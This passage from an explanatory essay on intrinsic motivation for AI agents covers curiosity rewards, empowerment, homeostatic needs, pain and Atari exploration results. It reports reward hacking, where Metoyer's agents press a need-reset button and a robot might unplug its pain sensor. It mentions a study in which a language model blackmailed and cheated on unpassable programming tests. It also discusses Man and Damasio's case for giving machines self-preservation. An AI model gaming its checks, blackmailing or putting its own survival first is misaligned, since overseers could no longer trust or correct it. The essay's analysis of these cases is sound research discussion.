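| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.8 | 4 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the robot's curiosity reward is its prediction error, it gets more reward from the static than from the washing machine's display on every visit, and the difference grows as it learns the display's sequence. Eventually it will get almost nothing from the display and still get 1 from the static. With β at 0.1 and one look a second, the robot earns 6 points a minute in front of the television, compared with 1 point for a delivery that takes a minute.

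Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. A coin would cause the same problem, since the robot could keep flipping it forever and predict wrongly half the time. Visit counts don't solve the problem if the robot counts images, because almost every frame of static is new to it.

But an agent can predict badly for any of four reasons, according to Burda and colleagues. It may have seen too few similar cases, as with a drawer it has never opened. The outcome may be random. The agent may lack information it needs, or its model may be too simple to use that information; if people choose mugs according to phone calls the robot can't hear, it will keep guessing wrong. Finally, the training process may fail to find a good prediction even though one exists. Prediction error is a sensible guide to exploration only when it comes from the first reason, but the robot receives a single number that combines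 all four.

Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that no amount of data would reduce. A good curiosity reward should respond only to the epistemic kind. Hou, An and Du (2025) still describe the noisy-TV problem as open in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, because separating the two kinds usually takes either strong assumptions about the environment or a lot of data. An agent can waste much of its early training on noise while it collects that data.

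### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in 1991, and Burda and colleagues also cite him for the prediction-error reward that improvement was meant to correct. In its simple form, the formula for learning progress is

i = ‖s′ − f_old(s, a)‖ − ‖s′ − f_new(s, a)‖

where f_old is the agent's prediction before it learned from its latest experience and f_new is its prediction afterwards. In the example, the washing machine brings 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 while the static brings 0 each time. The robot prefers the washing machine and, once it knows the sequence, has no reason to watch that either.

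There is a more exact version for an agent that assigns probabilities to different models of the world:

i = KL[ p(θ | old data and new observation) ‖ p(θ | old data) ]

The symbol θ stands for the settings of the agent's model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The agent gets reward to the extent that an observation changes its beliefs about how the world works. A frame of static is hard to predict, but once an agent knows it is looking at static, another frame gives it no reason to change its beliefs.

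Schmidhuber later put the idea in terms of compression. An agent that notices the pattern in a thousand alternating zeros and ones can shorten them to "01, 500 times". It could receive reward for each such saving, and would get none from static, which has no shorter description. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he claims that this principle explains essential aspects of beauty, science, music and jokes as well as curiosity. In his formal theory of 2010, agents design their own experiments to find regularities that are new to them but learnable.

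Learning progress can also mislead an agent, because some learnable things are slow to start. A robot listening to an unfamiliar language might have errors of 1, 1, 1 and 1 over its first four visits and only begin to make sense of it on the fiftieth. After four visits, the language looks exactly like static, so an agent that seeks progress will leave before making any. Real measurements also fluctuate, so a lucky guess about the static can look like improvement.

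Burda and colleagues had a more practical objection, which was that measuring improvement takes too much computation to use on a large scale. They proposed random network distillation instead. It uses two neural networks. The first, g, has random settings that never change, and it turns any picture x into a list of numbers. The second, p, learns to copy the first by training on the pictures that the agent has seen. The curiosity reward is the difference between their outputs:

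i = ‖p(x) − g(x)‖²

The numbers are arbitrary, but p copies g well on familiar kinds of picture and badly on unfamiliar ones, so the difference between their outputs indicates novelty. The agent now predicts the output of a fixed calculation instead of what happens next. That calculation contains no randomness, and p could in principle reproduce it.

To check the idea, Burda and colleagues trained the second network, p, on a mixture of handwritten zeros and examples of one other digit. The more examples of the other digit p had seen, the smaller its error on new examples of that digit. Ordinary training did not teach p to copy g perfectly on every possible picture. If it had, nothing would have seemed new again.

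A later paper, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), tries to fix the inconsistency of the bonus by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution, which allows a statistical analysis of how the reward settles down. The fix assumes that the targets for different situations are independent, which the paper acknowledges may not hold for similar ones. A television can still be a distraction, because each frame of static is a slightly different picture, and p may need many frames before its error on the next one is small.

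Hou and colleagues returned to learning progress and found a way to measure it that takes less computation. Their agent has a second network that learns the typical size of the agent's past prediction errors in each kind of situation. The reward is the logarithm of that estimate minus the logarithm of the current error, so it depends on the proportion by which the error has fallen. The washing machine would give rewards of 0.47, 0.51 and 0.41. They use typical past error because comparing the current error with that of one particular earlier prediction can give a negative result even when the agent has learned something.

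They describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, which suggests that the two rise and fall together. But they prove only that the reward is never below a fixed multiple of the information gain, so a large reward could still accompany a small gain.

Their experiments are more persuasive. In one, an image of a 0 always led to the same 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress reward fell to about zero for both within roughly 150 training steps. A rival method, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps and favoured the random digits in the meantime.

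In another experiment, the agents drove a simulated car in a valley. Hou and colleagues divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and filled its view with random numbers, much like a remote control for a noisy television. These are the results for four of the seven methods:

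| What the agent gets reward for | Cells reached, no noise | Cells reached, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on controllable features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

In the method with the largest fall, the agent ignores whatever it can't control. It learns to infer which action it took from what it saw before and after, and measures surprise only on the features that help with this. Belikov recommends this as an easy workaround, and it should work when the agent has no control over the television. It did badly here, probably because the agent itself switched on the noise, so the noise counted as something it could control.

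Rewarding disagreement worked better. The agent trains several predictors and gets reward where their predictions differ, such as for a drawer that rarely appears in their training data. After enough training on static, the predictors should all predict the same average grey, and the reward disappears.

Noise reduced exploration least in agents rewarded for learning progress, but without noise these agents explored less than several rivals. With noise, their lead over agents rewarded for disagreement was smaller than the variation between their own five runs. The experiment supports Schmidhuber's claim that progress is safer to reward than surprise. It doesn't show that progress is the best reward for every environment, and designers don't always know in advance how noisy an environment will be.

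### Empowerment

Cannell regards curiosity as only part of what drives a learner. The drive he puts first is empowerment, which rewards an agent for having many different results within its reach. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* proposes it as a nearly universal goal, so that designers needn't invent and adjust a new one for each case. For a single step, the formula is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

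where A is the agent's action, S′ is the situation that follows, and I is the amount of information that one carries about the other. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. The information is the difference between two uncertainties:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

The first term measures how varied the next situation could be. The second measures how uncertain it remains once we know which action the agent took.

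A robot in a hall with four open doors can reach four different rooms, and each action has a definite result, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a closed cupboard, where no action changes anything, its empowerment is 0. In front of a screen full of static, both terms are large and equal, because the static is just as unpredictable whatever the robot does. Its empowerment is again 0, so this drive avoids the original noisy-TV problem.

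Empowerment has a different trap. If the television has 16 channels, each showing a different still picture, a robot with the remote control has 4 bits of empowerment, twice as much as in the hall, and could spend its life changing channels. Belikov compares this to people who get hooked on computer games, where every button has an immediate and predictable effect, and calls the general problem "camping on a toy". He thinks it affects all rewards based on information. For example, each throw of a fair die gives log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information about the die's position, so an agent rewarded for learning the present state of the world could go on throwing it indefinitely. An agent rewarded only for improving its model would stop once it knew that the die was fair.

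Cannell lists simple worlds in which agents use keys, escape predators, open doors and learn to walk when their only goal is an approximation of empowerment. He also says these agents often start with a model of how their actions work, which a beginner doesn't have. A robot that can't yet predict what its wheels do can't tell whether it has more options in the hall or in the cupboard. Cannell answers that such an agent must explore first, which makes curiosity a subgoal of empowerment. But Byrnes's argument applies to this subgoal too, because an agent that knows nothing can't work out that it should explore to gain control. Somebody would have to build in the curiosity separately.

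Byrnes would leave empowerment out and keep curiosity, because he thinks an agent that learns enough about the world will come to seek influence as a means, much as people learn to value money. Cannell tends to treat the two drives as nearly interchangeable, since each can lead to the other. The researcher David Abel has defined plasticity, roughly how much an agent's observations can change its actions, as the mirror image of empowerment. According to Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026), he proved that no agent can maximise both at once. This recent result suggests some caution about combining curiosity with empowerment, because a curious agent gains little from its discoveries if they can't change its behaviour, though plasticity and curiosity are not the same.

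### What a curious machine would attend to

Byrnes doesn't think a curiosity drive would be enough. On its own it would be undirected, and the machine might never take an interest in anything its designers care about. It might study the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology completely, or spend eternity running Rule 110 in its head. Rule 110 updates a row of black and white cells, setting each cell's next colour only from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. This produces patterns so intricate that the rule can, in principle, carry out any computation.

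Rewarding learning progress doesn't prevent this problem. Static earns the agent no reward because it has no structure to learn, but clouds and the cellular automaton Rule 110 have plenty. An agent that kept finding deeper patterns in them would keep earning reward without learning anything about mugs or its owner. It could even compute Rule 110 internally, without using a camera.

Byrnes therefore suggests a second drive, to pay attention to certain things such as human activities, language or technology. He isn't certain it is necessary, and thinks it too might be needed only early in training. His evidence comes largely from newborn babies, whose brainstems seem to direct their attention to human faces and speech sounds.

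Byrnes explains how a brain could be drawn to faces before it has learned what a face is. The brain has two systems for processing what the eyes see. The visual cortex learns its categories from experience, so genes can't specify in advance which of its cells will come to represent faces. The brainstem has a cruder visual system that doesn't depend on such learning. In mice, it contains a detector for a dark shape growing larger overhead, connected directly to the circuits for running away because the shape is often a bird of prey. A rough face detector could work in the same way, while the cortex learns the rest.

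Designers could copy this arrangement without much difficulty. The software would have to detect speech but not understand it, and Byrnes notes that existing software can distinguish speech from other sounds. Suppose the household robot makes 0.1 units of learning progress a minute by watching clouds and 0.06 by listening to its owners. If its designers doubled the curiosity reward whenever the software detected speech, listening to the owners would bring a reward of 0.12 a minute, and the robot would listen to them instead of watching clouds.

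Cannell doesn't think this is necessary. Babies hear people talking for much of the day, and he argues that any competent learner will form a model of speech from that exposure alone. A speech detector in the brainstem may speed up the learning, but he doesn't believe it is essential. He also thinks that an agent with a drive for empowerment wouldn't get stuck on Rule 110, because contemplating patterns gives it no influence over the world. It would have good reason to study people, who can do a great deal for it.

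Cannell is probably right that exposure can replace the drive when somebody else controls what the learner receives. A language model takes in human text because its developers supply nothing else, so it doesn't need a drive to look at text instead of clouds. Byrnes's worry is harder to dismiss for a learner like the household robot, which chooses where to point its camera. Cannell's confidence in empowerment also depends on measuring influence over the wider world. A robot that measured its influence one step at a time would have no reason to explore beyond the remote control.

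Belikov doubts that a better formula can remove such traps, and suggests changing the environment so that an agent can't stay in them. People who love computer games, for example, still have to stop and eat. He proposes giving agents a limited store of energy and making their movements weaker or less reliable as it runs down. A robot changing channels would lose control of its fingers as its battery drained, which would reduce its empowerment. To keep its options open, it would have to put down the remote control and go to its charger.

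## The view that a mind needs pleasure, pain and bodily needs

Belikov treats an agent's need for energy mainly as a way to keep its curiosity from causing problems. Other researchers consider bodily needs more fundamental. They think an agent's goals must depend on its own condition, as an animal's depend on hunger, thirst and pain, and that a machine with nothing to gain or lose has no reason of its own to do anything.

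### Machines with something to lose

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argue for this view in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Man and Damasio say an intelligent agent should have a goal of its own, self-preservation. Animals preserve themselves through homeostasis, the regulation of internal quantities such as temperature within the range that life requires. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mental expression of how well this regulation is working, and think a machine that regulated itself in a similar way might acquire something equivalent.

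Most robots are hard to damage. A paper cut, for example, does nothing to a steel arm. Man and Damasio therefore suggest building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect and repair a tear in its skin. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expect such a robot to find solutions that nobody programmed, because it would be concerned with its own survival. They would also give it empathy, to stop it from protecting itself at our expense.

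*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines an agent as vulnerable when its condition affects its ability to look after that condition. A body can be fragile without being vulnerable in this sense. Suppose the household robot's wheels slow down as its battery runs low. The longer it waits to recharge, the longer it needs to reach the charger, until it can't get there at all. Even if designers removed a penalty for a low battery, the slow wheels would still hinder every plan the robot made.

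In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried the idea on a program that recognises handwritten digits. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise the program's learning rate (the size of the correction it makes after a mistake), and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. At regular intervals, the program received a digit, predicted its effect, and simulated how accurate it would be on recent examples with and without that effect. It accepted the effect only if the simulated accuracy was higher with it.

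The researchers then made the world unstable by swapping labels, so that every picture of a 0 might now count as a 9. With no swaps, the vulnerable program was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one with a fixed learning rate. At 500 swaps per pass through the data, or one every 100 digits, the ordinary program's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the vulnerable program kept learning.

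The program may have done better because it could adjust its learning rate to suit the conditions, rather than because it was vulnerable. Its rivals either kept their learning rates fixed or changed them at random. In the pseudocode that Man and colleagues published, the learning rate moves in the direction the program predicted, so mistaking a 2 for a 7 doesn't have an effect on the rate that the program failed to predict. A program that tried higher and lower rates and kept whichever worked might do just as well without being vulnerable. The researchers acknowledge that they used only two simple sets of pictures and didn't compare their program with standard methods that adjust the size of each correction.

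Agents with simulated bodies provide some support for this view. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) reports that agents that used their internal state to choose a strategy did better than standard designs, and that their lead grew as the environment became more complex. An agent therefore benefits from information about its own condition. But a planner could use that information without wanting anything for its body, just as it can use information about a door without wanting anything for the door.

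### Reward as relief

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, showed how to turn a bodily need into a reward function. They start with the distance between the agent's condition and its set level, and give the agent reward for reducing that distance. In a simplified case with one need, a set level of 100 and squared distance, the formulas are

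D(h) = (100 − h)²

r = D(h before) − D(h after)

where h is the agent's energy level and r is the reward. Suppose each meal adds 10 units of energy.

| Energy before | Energy after | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 110 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The first meal is worth three times as much as an identical second meal, and the third makes the agent worse off. By contrast, the household robot gets the same point for delivering its thousandth mug as for its first. The designers of a homeostatic agent don't need separate rules for hunger and overeating, because both follow from the distance.

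Animals have several needs at once, so the full formula combines them:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the level of need i, hᵢ* is its set level, and n and m control how steeply D rises. If n is 4 and m is 2, an agent with only one unmet need gets the rewards in the table. If its water level is also at 80, the first meal brings a reward of about 153 instead of 300, because D stays high until the agent drinks. Thirst makes food less rewarding, which is one of the patterns in animal behaviour that Keramati and Gutkin set out to explain. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an alternative in which a separate learner handles each need and the learners compete to choose the next action.

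If the rewards are simply added up, the total depends only on where the agent starts and ends, so the agent has no reason to avoid nearly starving on the way. An agent whose energy rises from 80 to 90 to 100 earns 300 + 100 = 400. An agent whose energy falls from 80 to 20 and then recovers to 100 earns −6,000 + 6,400, which is also 400. Discounting later rewards solves this problem. If a reward one step later counts for only 0.9 as much, the first route is worth 390 and the second −240. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, for any agent that discounts the future, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set levels, with later deviations discounted in the same way.

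Such an agent can also act before a need arises. In experiments that Keramati and Gutkin describe, a signal came before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature disappeared, because the animals learned to warm themselves when the signal came. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response from homeostatic reward alone. A household robot with this kind of reward could learn to charge its battery before a long errand.

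The proof concerns which behaviour the reward favours, and an actual learner may not find that behaviour. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents received reward both for the task and for relieving three artificial needs: to see something new, to pick something up and to open a door. Metoyer gave some of them an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

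The agents did badly even by their own reward. An agent can't collect more relief than the needs it starts with, so one that didn't solve the task could earn at most 0.75 in an episode. Metoyer later checked 200 layouts, and in every one an agent could press the button once or twice, still solve the task and earn at least 1.46. But the agents kept acting almost at random. In the door task, a penalty of 0.1 for each press restored success in every run. A need directs an agent towards useful work only if the work is the easiest way to relieve it, which isn't the case for a robot that can reset its own battery reading.

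### LeCun's fixed cost module

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, also wanted to put a machine's basic motives in a part that learning can't change. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sets out his design. An "intrinsic cost" module measures the agent's immediate discomfort as a single number, and a second module, the critic, learns to predict that number for situations further ahead:

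C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The first term is the intrinsic cost of situation s, and the second is the critic's prediction. The agent tries to keep the total low. For a robot, LeCun suggests intrinsic costs for excessive force on its joints, dangerous heat and low energy, which he compares to pain and hunger. The critic is much like a value function, with costs in place of rewards.

The agent can learn from a cost without incurring it. It proposes a series of actions, uses its model of the world to predict the results, adds up the costs of the predicted situations, and looks for a series with a lower total cost. It then takes the first action and plans again. If a robot's model predicts that reaching across the stove will overheat its gripper, the robot assigns that plan a high cost before moving the gripper.

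LeCun wants the intrinsic cost fixed so that the agent's behaviour can't collapse or drift towards something bad. This protection is incomplete because the module contains several costs, and the configurator, another part of the system, sets their weights. If it could set the weight for heat to zero, heat would not affect the robot's plans, even though the heat sensor and the rule that reads it were unchanged. Designers would need to set a minimum for some of the weights and choose costs that don't depend on what the robot has learned to recognise. Unlike a rule based on a temperature reading, a fixed rule about "danger" could change in effect during training as what the robot had learned to classify as danger changed.

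LeCun concludes that machines of this kind will inevitably have the equivalent of emotions. Pain and pleasure would correspond to the intrinsic cost, and fear and elation to the critic's predictions. He doesn't speculate about whether the machine would be conscious. In his design, "discomfort" is whatever the agent tries to reduce, so any agent with a cost to minimise would have it. His list of possible costs goes well beyond bodily needs and includes rewards for curiosity, standing up and human company. The design gives an agent's goals a fixed base, but that base doesn't have to be the agent's own survival.

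### One rule for needs and curiosity

LeCun's module has separate terms for bodily needs and curiosity, but the neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that both come from a single rule: an organism acts to reduce the surprise it expects. Surprise here means the quantity −ln p, where p is the probability of what happens under the organism's model of itself and its world. An organism usually can't calculate this directly, so in Friston's theory it reduces a related quantity called free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise.

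This is closely related to hunger. Keramati and Gutkin point out that their distance D can be interpreted as surprise. Suppose a robot's model assigns probabilities to its energy level along a bell curve centred on 100, with a standard deviation of 10. A level of 80 then carries 2 more units of surprise than a level of 100, and a level of 90 carries 0.5 more. Moving from 80 to 90 therefore removes 1.5 units and moving from 90 to 100 removes 0.5, the same three-to-one ratio as in the table. The robot charges its battery because its model treats a low battery as improbable for a robot of its kind.

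Curiosity enters when the agent chooses between plans. The usual formula for the expected free energy of a plan is

G = expected surprise − expected information gain

and the agent prefers the plan with the lowest G. The first term measures how far the results would be from what the agent expects of itself, and the second measures how much it would learn. Suppose the robot is at 80 and knows that its charger is in one of two rooms, with equal probability. If it stays put, G is 2. If it looks round the corner to see which room it is, its energy hardly changes but it gains ln 2, or 0.69, units of information, so G is 1.31. It looks. Once it knows where the charger is, there is nothing more to gain from looking, and it goes to charge its battery.

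The robot would get the same 0.69 for finding out whether a picture round the corner shows a ship or a horse, if it had thought the two equally likely. An agent that calculates the value of information would ignore the picture unless the answer could change what it did. The free-energy formula counts the information even if the robot can't use it, so it contains a curiosity drive after all. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021) that this drive doesn't follow from minimising free energy. Their own extension of free energy to future events, which they consider the natural one, discourages exploration. If they are right, Friston's theory combines needs and curiosity in one formula without deriving both from one rule.

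An older objection is that an agent that wanted to avoid surprise would find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing unexpected happens in one. Animals don't do this. Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on the creature. An animal that expects to be fed and to move about would find a long stay in the dark very surprising. In the robot's case, the camera would produce no surprise, but surprise from the battery would rise from 0 to 2 to 8 as its charge fell from 100 to 80 to 60, so the robot would leave to find its charger.

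The reply works, but it builds the robot's needs into its expectations. The robot leaves because its designers gave it a firm expectation of a full battery. They also have to prevent it from revising that expectation through experience, because a robot that learned to expect an empty battery would no longer be surprised by one and would stay in the dark. LeCun fixes his intrinsic cost for the same reason. The free-energy account describes an agent's needs in terms of probability, but the designer still has to choose them.

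### The chess program with nothing at stake

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a mind needs pleasure or pain. Their example in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* is Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than any human but is neither happy nor sad. Nobody thought Stockfish needed pleasure or pain, because the theories of how to predict and plan don't include them.

They also describe how a mind could learn from its mistakes without pain. An AI might want 200 strange things, add them up into a score, and choose whatever it expects to score highest. When an action scores worse than expected, the AI corrects the belief behind that expectation, which changes its later plans. An unpleasant feeling would add nothing. Such a mind also doesn't need a separate attachment to its own body. A chess player protects pawns when that helps to win, and being fond of them would probably make the player worse.

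The chess engine Stockfish is a counterexample to the claim that an agent's goals must be based on its own condition. It pursues checkmate with great skill, and it doesn't take the condition of the computer it runs on into account when choosing moves. Man and Damasio could reply that checkmate is its makers' goal, not its own. That may be true, but they also claim that self-preservation would make machines more capable, and Stockfish became very capable without it.

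Stockfish is weaker evidence about machines that move around in the world. It starts with the exact rules of chess, and no move can damage it, so it can lose a million practice games unharmed. A household robot has to discover many of the rules for itself, and some of the actions that would teach it those rules would also destroy its body. The titanium-cube argument concerns a mind that already predicts well, so it doesn't help with a robot that is still learning.

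### What pain adds to a negative reward

Suppose the quickest way to a mug takes the robot's gripper across a hot stove. This route saves enough time for 0.05 of a delivery, but it has a 1% chance of ruining the gripper, which would prevent 500 later deliveries. The expected loss is 5 deliveries, a hundred times the benefit. A robot that can calculate this will go round the stove even if it has never been burned.

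A robot that knows nothing about heat could learn about it by melting its gripper, but the damage would keep it from using what it learned. Correcting a belief after a failed prediction works only if the agent can try again. If the gripper melts at 200 degrees, a sensor that sends a negative reward at 60 lets the robot learn before it does that damage. This is the strongest reason to build in something like pain. It resembles Byrnes's reason for building in curiosity, since both give guidance that a beginner can't yet work out. Designers could instead give the robot the facts about heat, and about other dangers they can foresee, before they switch it on.

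A negative reward on its own is also too slow. If the robot has started a ten-second movement, a reward of −1 two seconds in changes the values it will use next time, but doesn't lift the gripper off the stove, so something else has to interrupt the movement. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) that any system that pursues its goals largely one at a time needs a way for urgent matters to interrupt it, and that emotion serves this purpose in people.

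However, an interruption doesn't require a drive. Many electric kettles have a switch that cuts the power if they boil dry, but the switch doesn't make anything rewarding or aversive to the kettle. A robot could have a similar switch in its gripper and a program that gives heat warnings priority over everything else. Pain in animals combines the reflex, the interruption and the lesson for next time, and it usually persists while an injury heals, so that the animal rests the injured part. Engineers can supply these functions separately and leave out any they don't need.

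The robot's designers would still have to decide how large the penalty should be and how long it should last. A robot that lost a point every second because of a bent finger it couldn't repair would soon lose far more than it could earn by delivering mugs. It might learn to unplug the sensor, which would work like the button that removed the needs of Metoyer's agents. A warning that the robot can't switch off is safer in this respect, but if the robot could never act against the warning, it couldn't reach into a fire to save somebody.

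### People without pain, and people who decide badly

A few people are born unable to feel pain, and their lives are the closest we have to an experiment on whether a mind can do without it. Cox and colleagues studied several such families from northern Pakistan in *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (2006). They first heard of a boy who earned money in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before he was 14, after jumping off a roof. The six people they examined had all bitten and injured their lips or tongues in early childhood, and several had broken bones that nobody noticed at the time.

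These people could feel touch and tell warm from cold, and their intelligence was normal. They had much of the information that a calculating agent would use, yet they still came to harm. Some of the injuries happened before they were old enough to understand a warning, which fits the idea that pain matters most to a beginner. The boy on the roof is harder to explain this way, but he had an audience, friends and a child's liking for risk, so we can't infer from his case what a careful planner would have done.

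The surgeon Paul Brand treated people with leprosy, which destroys the nerves in the hands and feet, and tried to build them a replacement for pain. *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), which he wrote with Philip Yancey, describes the attempt. His team fitted patients with pressure sensors that sounded an alarm when they gripped something too hard. Patients heard the alarm but often carried on. Electric shocks got more attention, but some patients switched the system off when they wanted to do something that would trigger it.

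Brand concluded that a warning must hurt and must be out of the patient's control. His evidence comes from a few patients and an unreliable device, but it suggests that people give too little weight to a warning they can ignore. A machine needn't share this weakness. A robot can check its temperature a hundred times a second without getting bored, and its program determines how much weight it gives a warning.

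Damasio's own evidence comes from patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes a man he calls Elliot, who did well on intelligence tests after the removal of a brain tumour and could list the likely results of different choices. Yet Elliot lost his job, his savings and his marriage through a series of poor decisions, and he described these events without distress. Another patient spent almost half an hour comparing two possible dates for an appointment, then agreed at once when Damasio suggested one.

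Damasio's explanation is that past experience marks each option with a good or bad bodily feeling, which removes most of the options before we start to reason. Without these feelings, he argues, we have too many options to reason through. He and his colleagues tested this with a gambling game. Two decks of cards paid $100 a card but lost money overall because of occasional heavy penalties, and two others paid $50 a card and made money overall. In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported that healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and started avoiding the bad decks, before they could explain why. The patients didn't sweat in anticipation, and some kept choosing the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

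Later experiments weakened the argument. Maia and McClelland (2004) questioned healthy players more carefully and found that the players usually knew which decks were better by the time they started choosing them, so bodily feelings may not have guided their choices before they had this knowledge. Fellows and Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks start with several wins, so a player has to reverse a first impression. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with the same kind of brain damage played about as well as healthy people.

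The patients may therefore have had trouble revising what they had learned. In reinforcement learning terms, this would be a fault in the value function, and an agent with no bodily needs would play just as badly if it couldn't update its estimates. Emotion can also lead to worse decisions. Damasio's indecisive patient had driven to the hospital on icy roads where other drivers panicked, braked and skidded. He felt no panic, followed the correct procedure and arrived safely.

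### Emotion-like states without a body

Language models provide a different kind of evidence because they have no body to maintain but learn from text written by people who do. In Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the "desperate" pattern affected blackmail, and strengthening it also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks with tests it couldn't pass honestly.

Other researchers have found similar patterns in other models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), Tak and colleagues located the parts of several models that infer what a person in a story feels. When they altered the models' internal representation of how that person judged the situation, such as whether somebody else was to blame, the emotion the models named changed in the way psychologists would expect. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), Wang and colleagues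 adjusted a model's internal components to make its writing express a chosen emotion, and succeeded in more than 99% of tests.

The last two studies changed what a model wrote about emotion or how emotional it sounded, and any good model of human writing should be able to vary both. Anthropic's result matters more here because the change affected what the model did. But the patterns didn't make the model more capable in these tests, and the "desperate" one made it behave worse.

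In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues told models to win as many points as possible in a simple game, but added that the option with the most points would cause them pain. Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose that option when the stated pain was mild and gave up the points once it passed a certain level. The word "pain" was not connected to any sensor or penalty. The models had learned from human writing how people weigh pain against other things, and they could act on that without having any condition of their own to protect.

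## Whether learners fail without a curiosity reward

If Byrnes is right, a learner that starts from scratch should fail where random behaviour earns no reward, and adding a curiosity reward should let it succeed. Most of the direct tests of this date from 2015 to 2020 and used video games. They are outdated, because the most capable systems now begin by learning from human text, but they are still the cleanest comparisons of learners with and without a curiosity reward.

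### Tests on video games, 2015 to 2018

*Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) described the deep Q-network, a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. For most of its training, it explored by pressing a random button 10% of the time. On 29 of the games it reached more than 75% of the score of a professional games tester. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0, while the tester scored 4,367. Getting the first key takes a long series of correct moves past drops and a rolling skull. Random button presses almost never produced that series, so the program had nothing to learn from.

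In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues gave a similar program a bonus for pictures it had rarely seen, as estimated by pseudo-counts. After 50 million frames, the program had visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the game's first level with the bonus and 2 without it.

The bonus may not account for all the progress that followed. In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), Ostrovski and colleagues improved the estimates of the counts. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they also noticed that a change to the learning rule helped when rewards were sparse. The household robot needed three deliveries before any value reached the hall, but the changed rule passes part of a reward straight back to every move that led to it. A program that reaches the key once by luck then learns much more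 from it, with or without the bonus.

Burda and colleagues tested random network distillation on six Atari games with rare rewards. They trained a standard learner for about two billion frames, with and without the bonus, and compared its average scores with those of human players:

| Game | Without bonus | With bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
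| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The result in Venture is just what Byrnes would predict. In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus more than tripled the score, but the learner without it still earned 2,497 points, while the deep Q-network had earned none. The learner without the bonus had about ten times as much playing time as the deep Q-network, and so more chances to get lucky. Both learners failed at Pitfall!, so curiosity isn't always enough either.

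In a companion study, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues removed the score and trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as the only reward. Depending on how the agent encoded the picture, it outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, and in Super Mario Bros. it reached 11 levels. The agents learned not to die, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. The researchers suggest that these results are partly due to game designers, who lay out games to draw a curious player onwards. Houses aren't laid out that way, so curiosity alone may not teach a robot as much in one.

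The same study includes a small but direct test of the start-up argument. The researchers put a single reward at the end of a three-dimensional maze. Agents trained on that reward alone never reached it, but agents that also had a curiosity reward learned to reach it.

### Learners that managed without it

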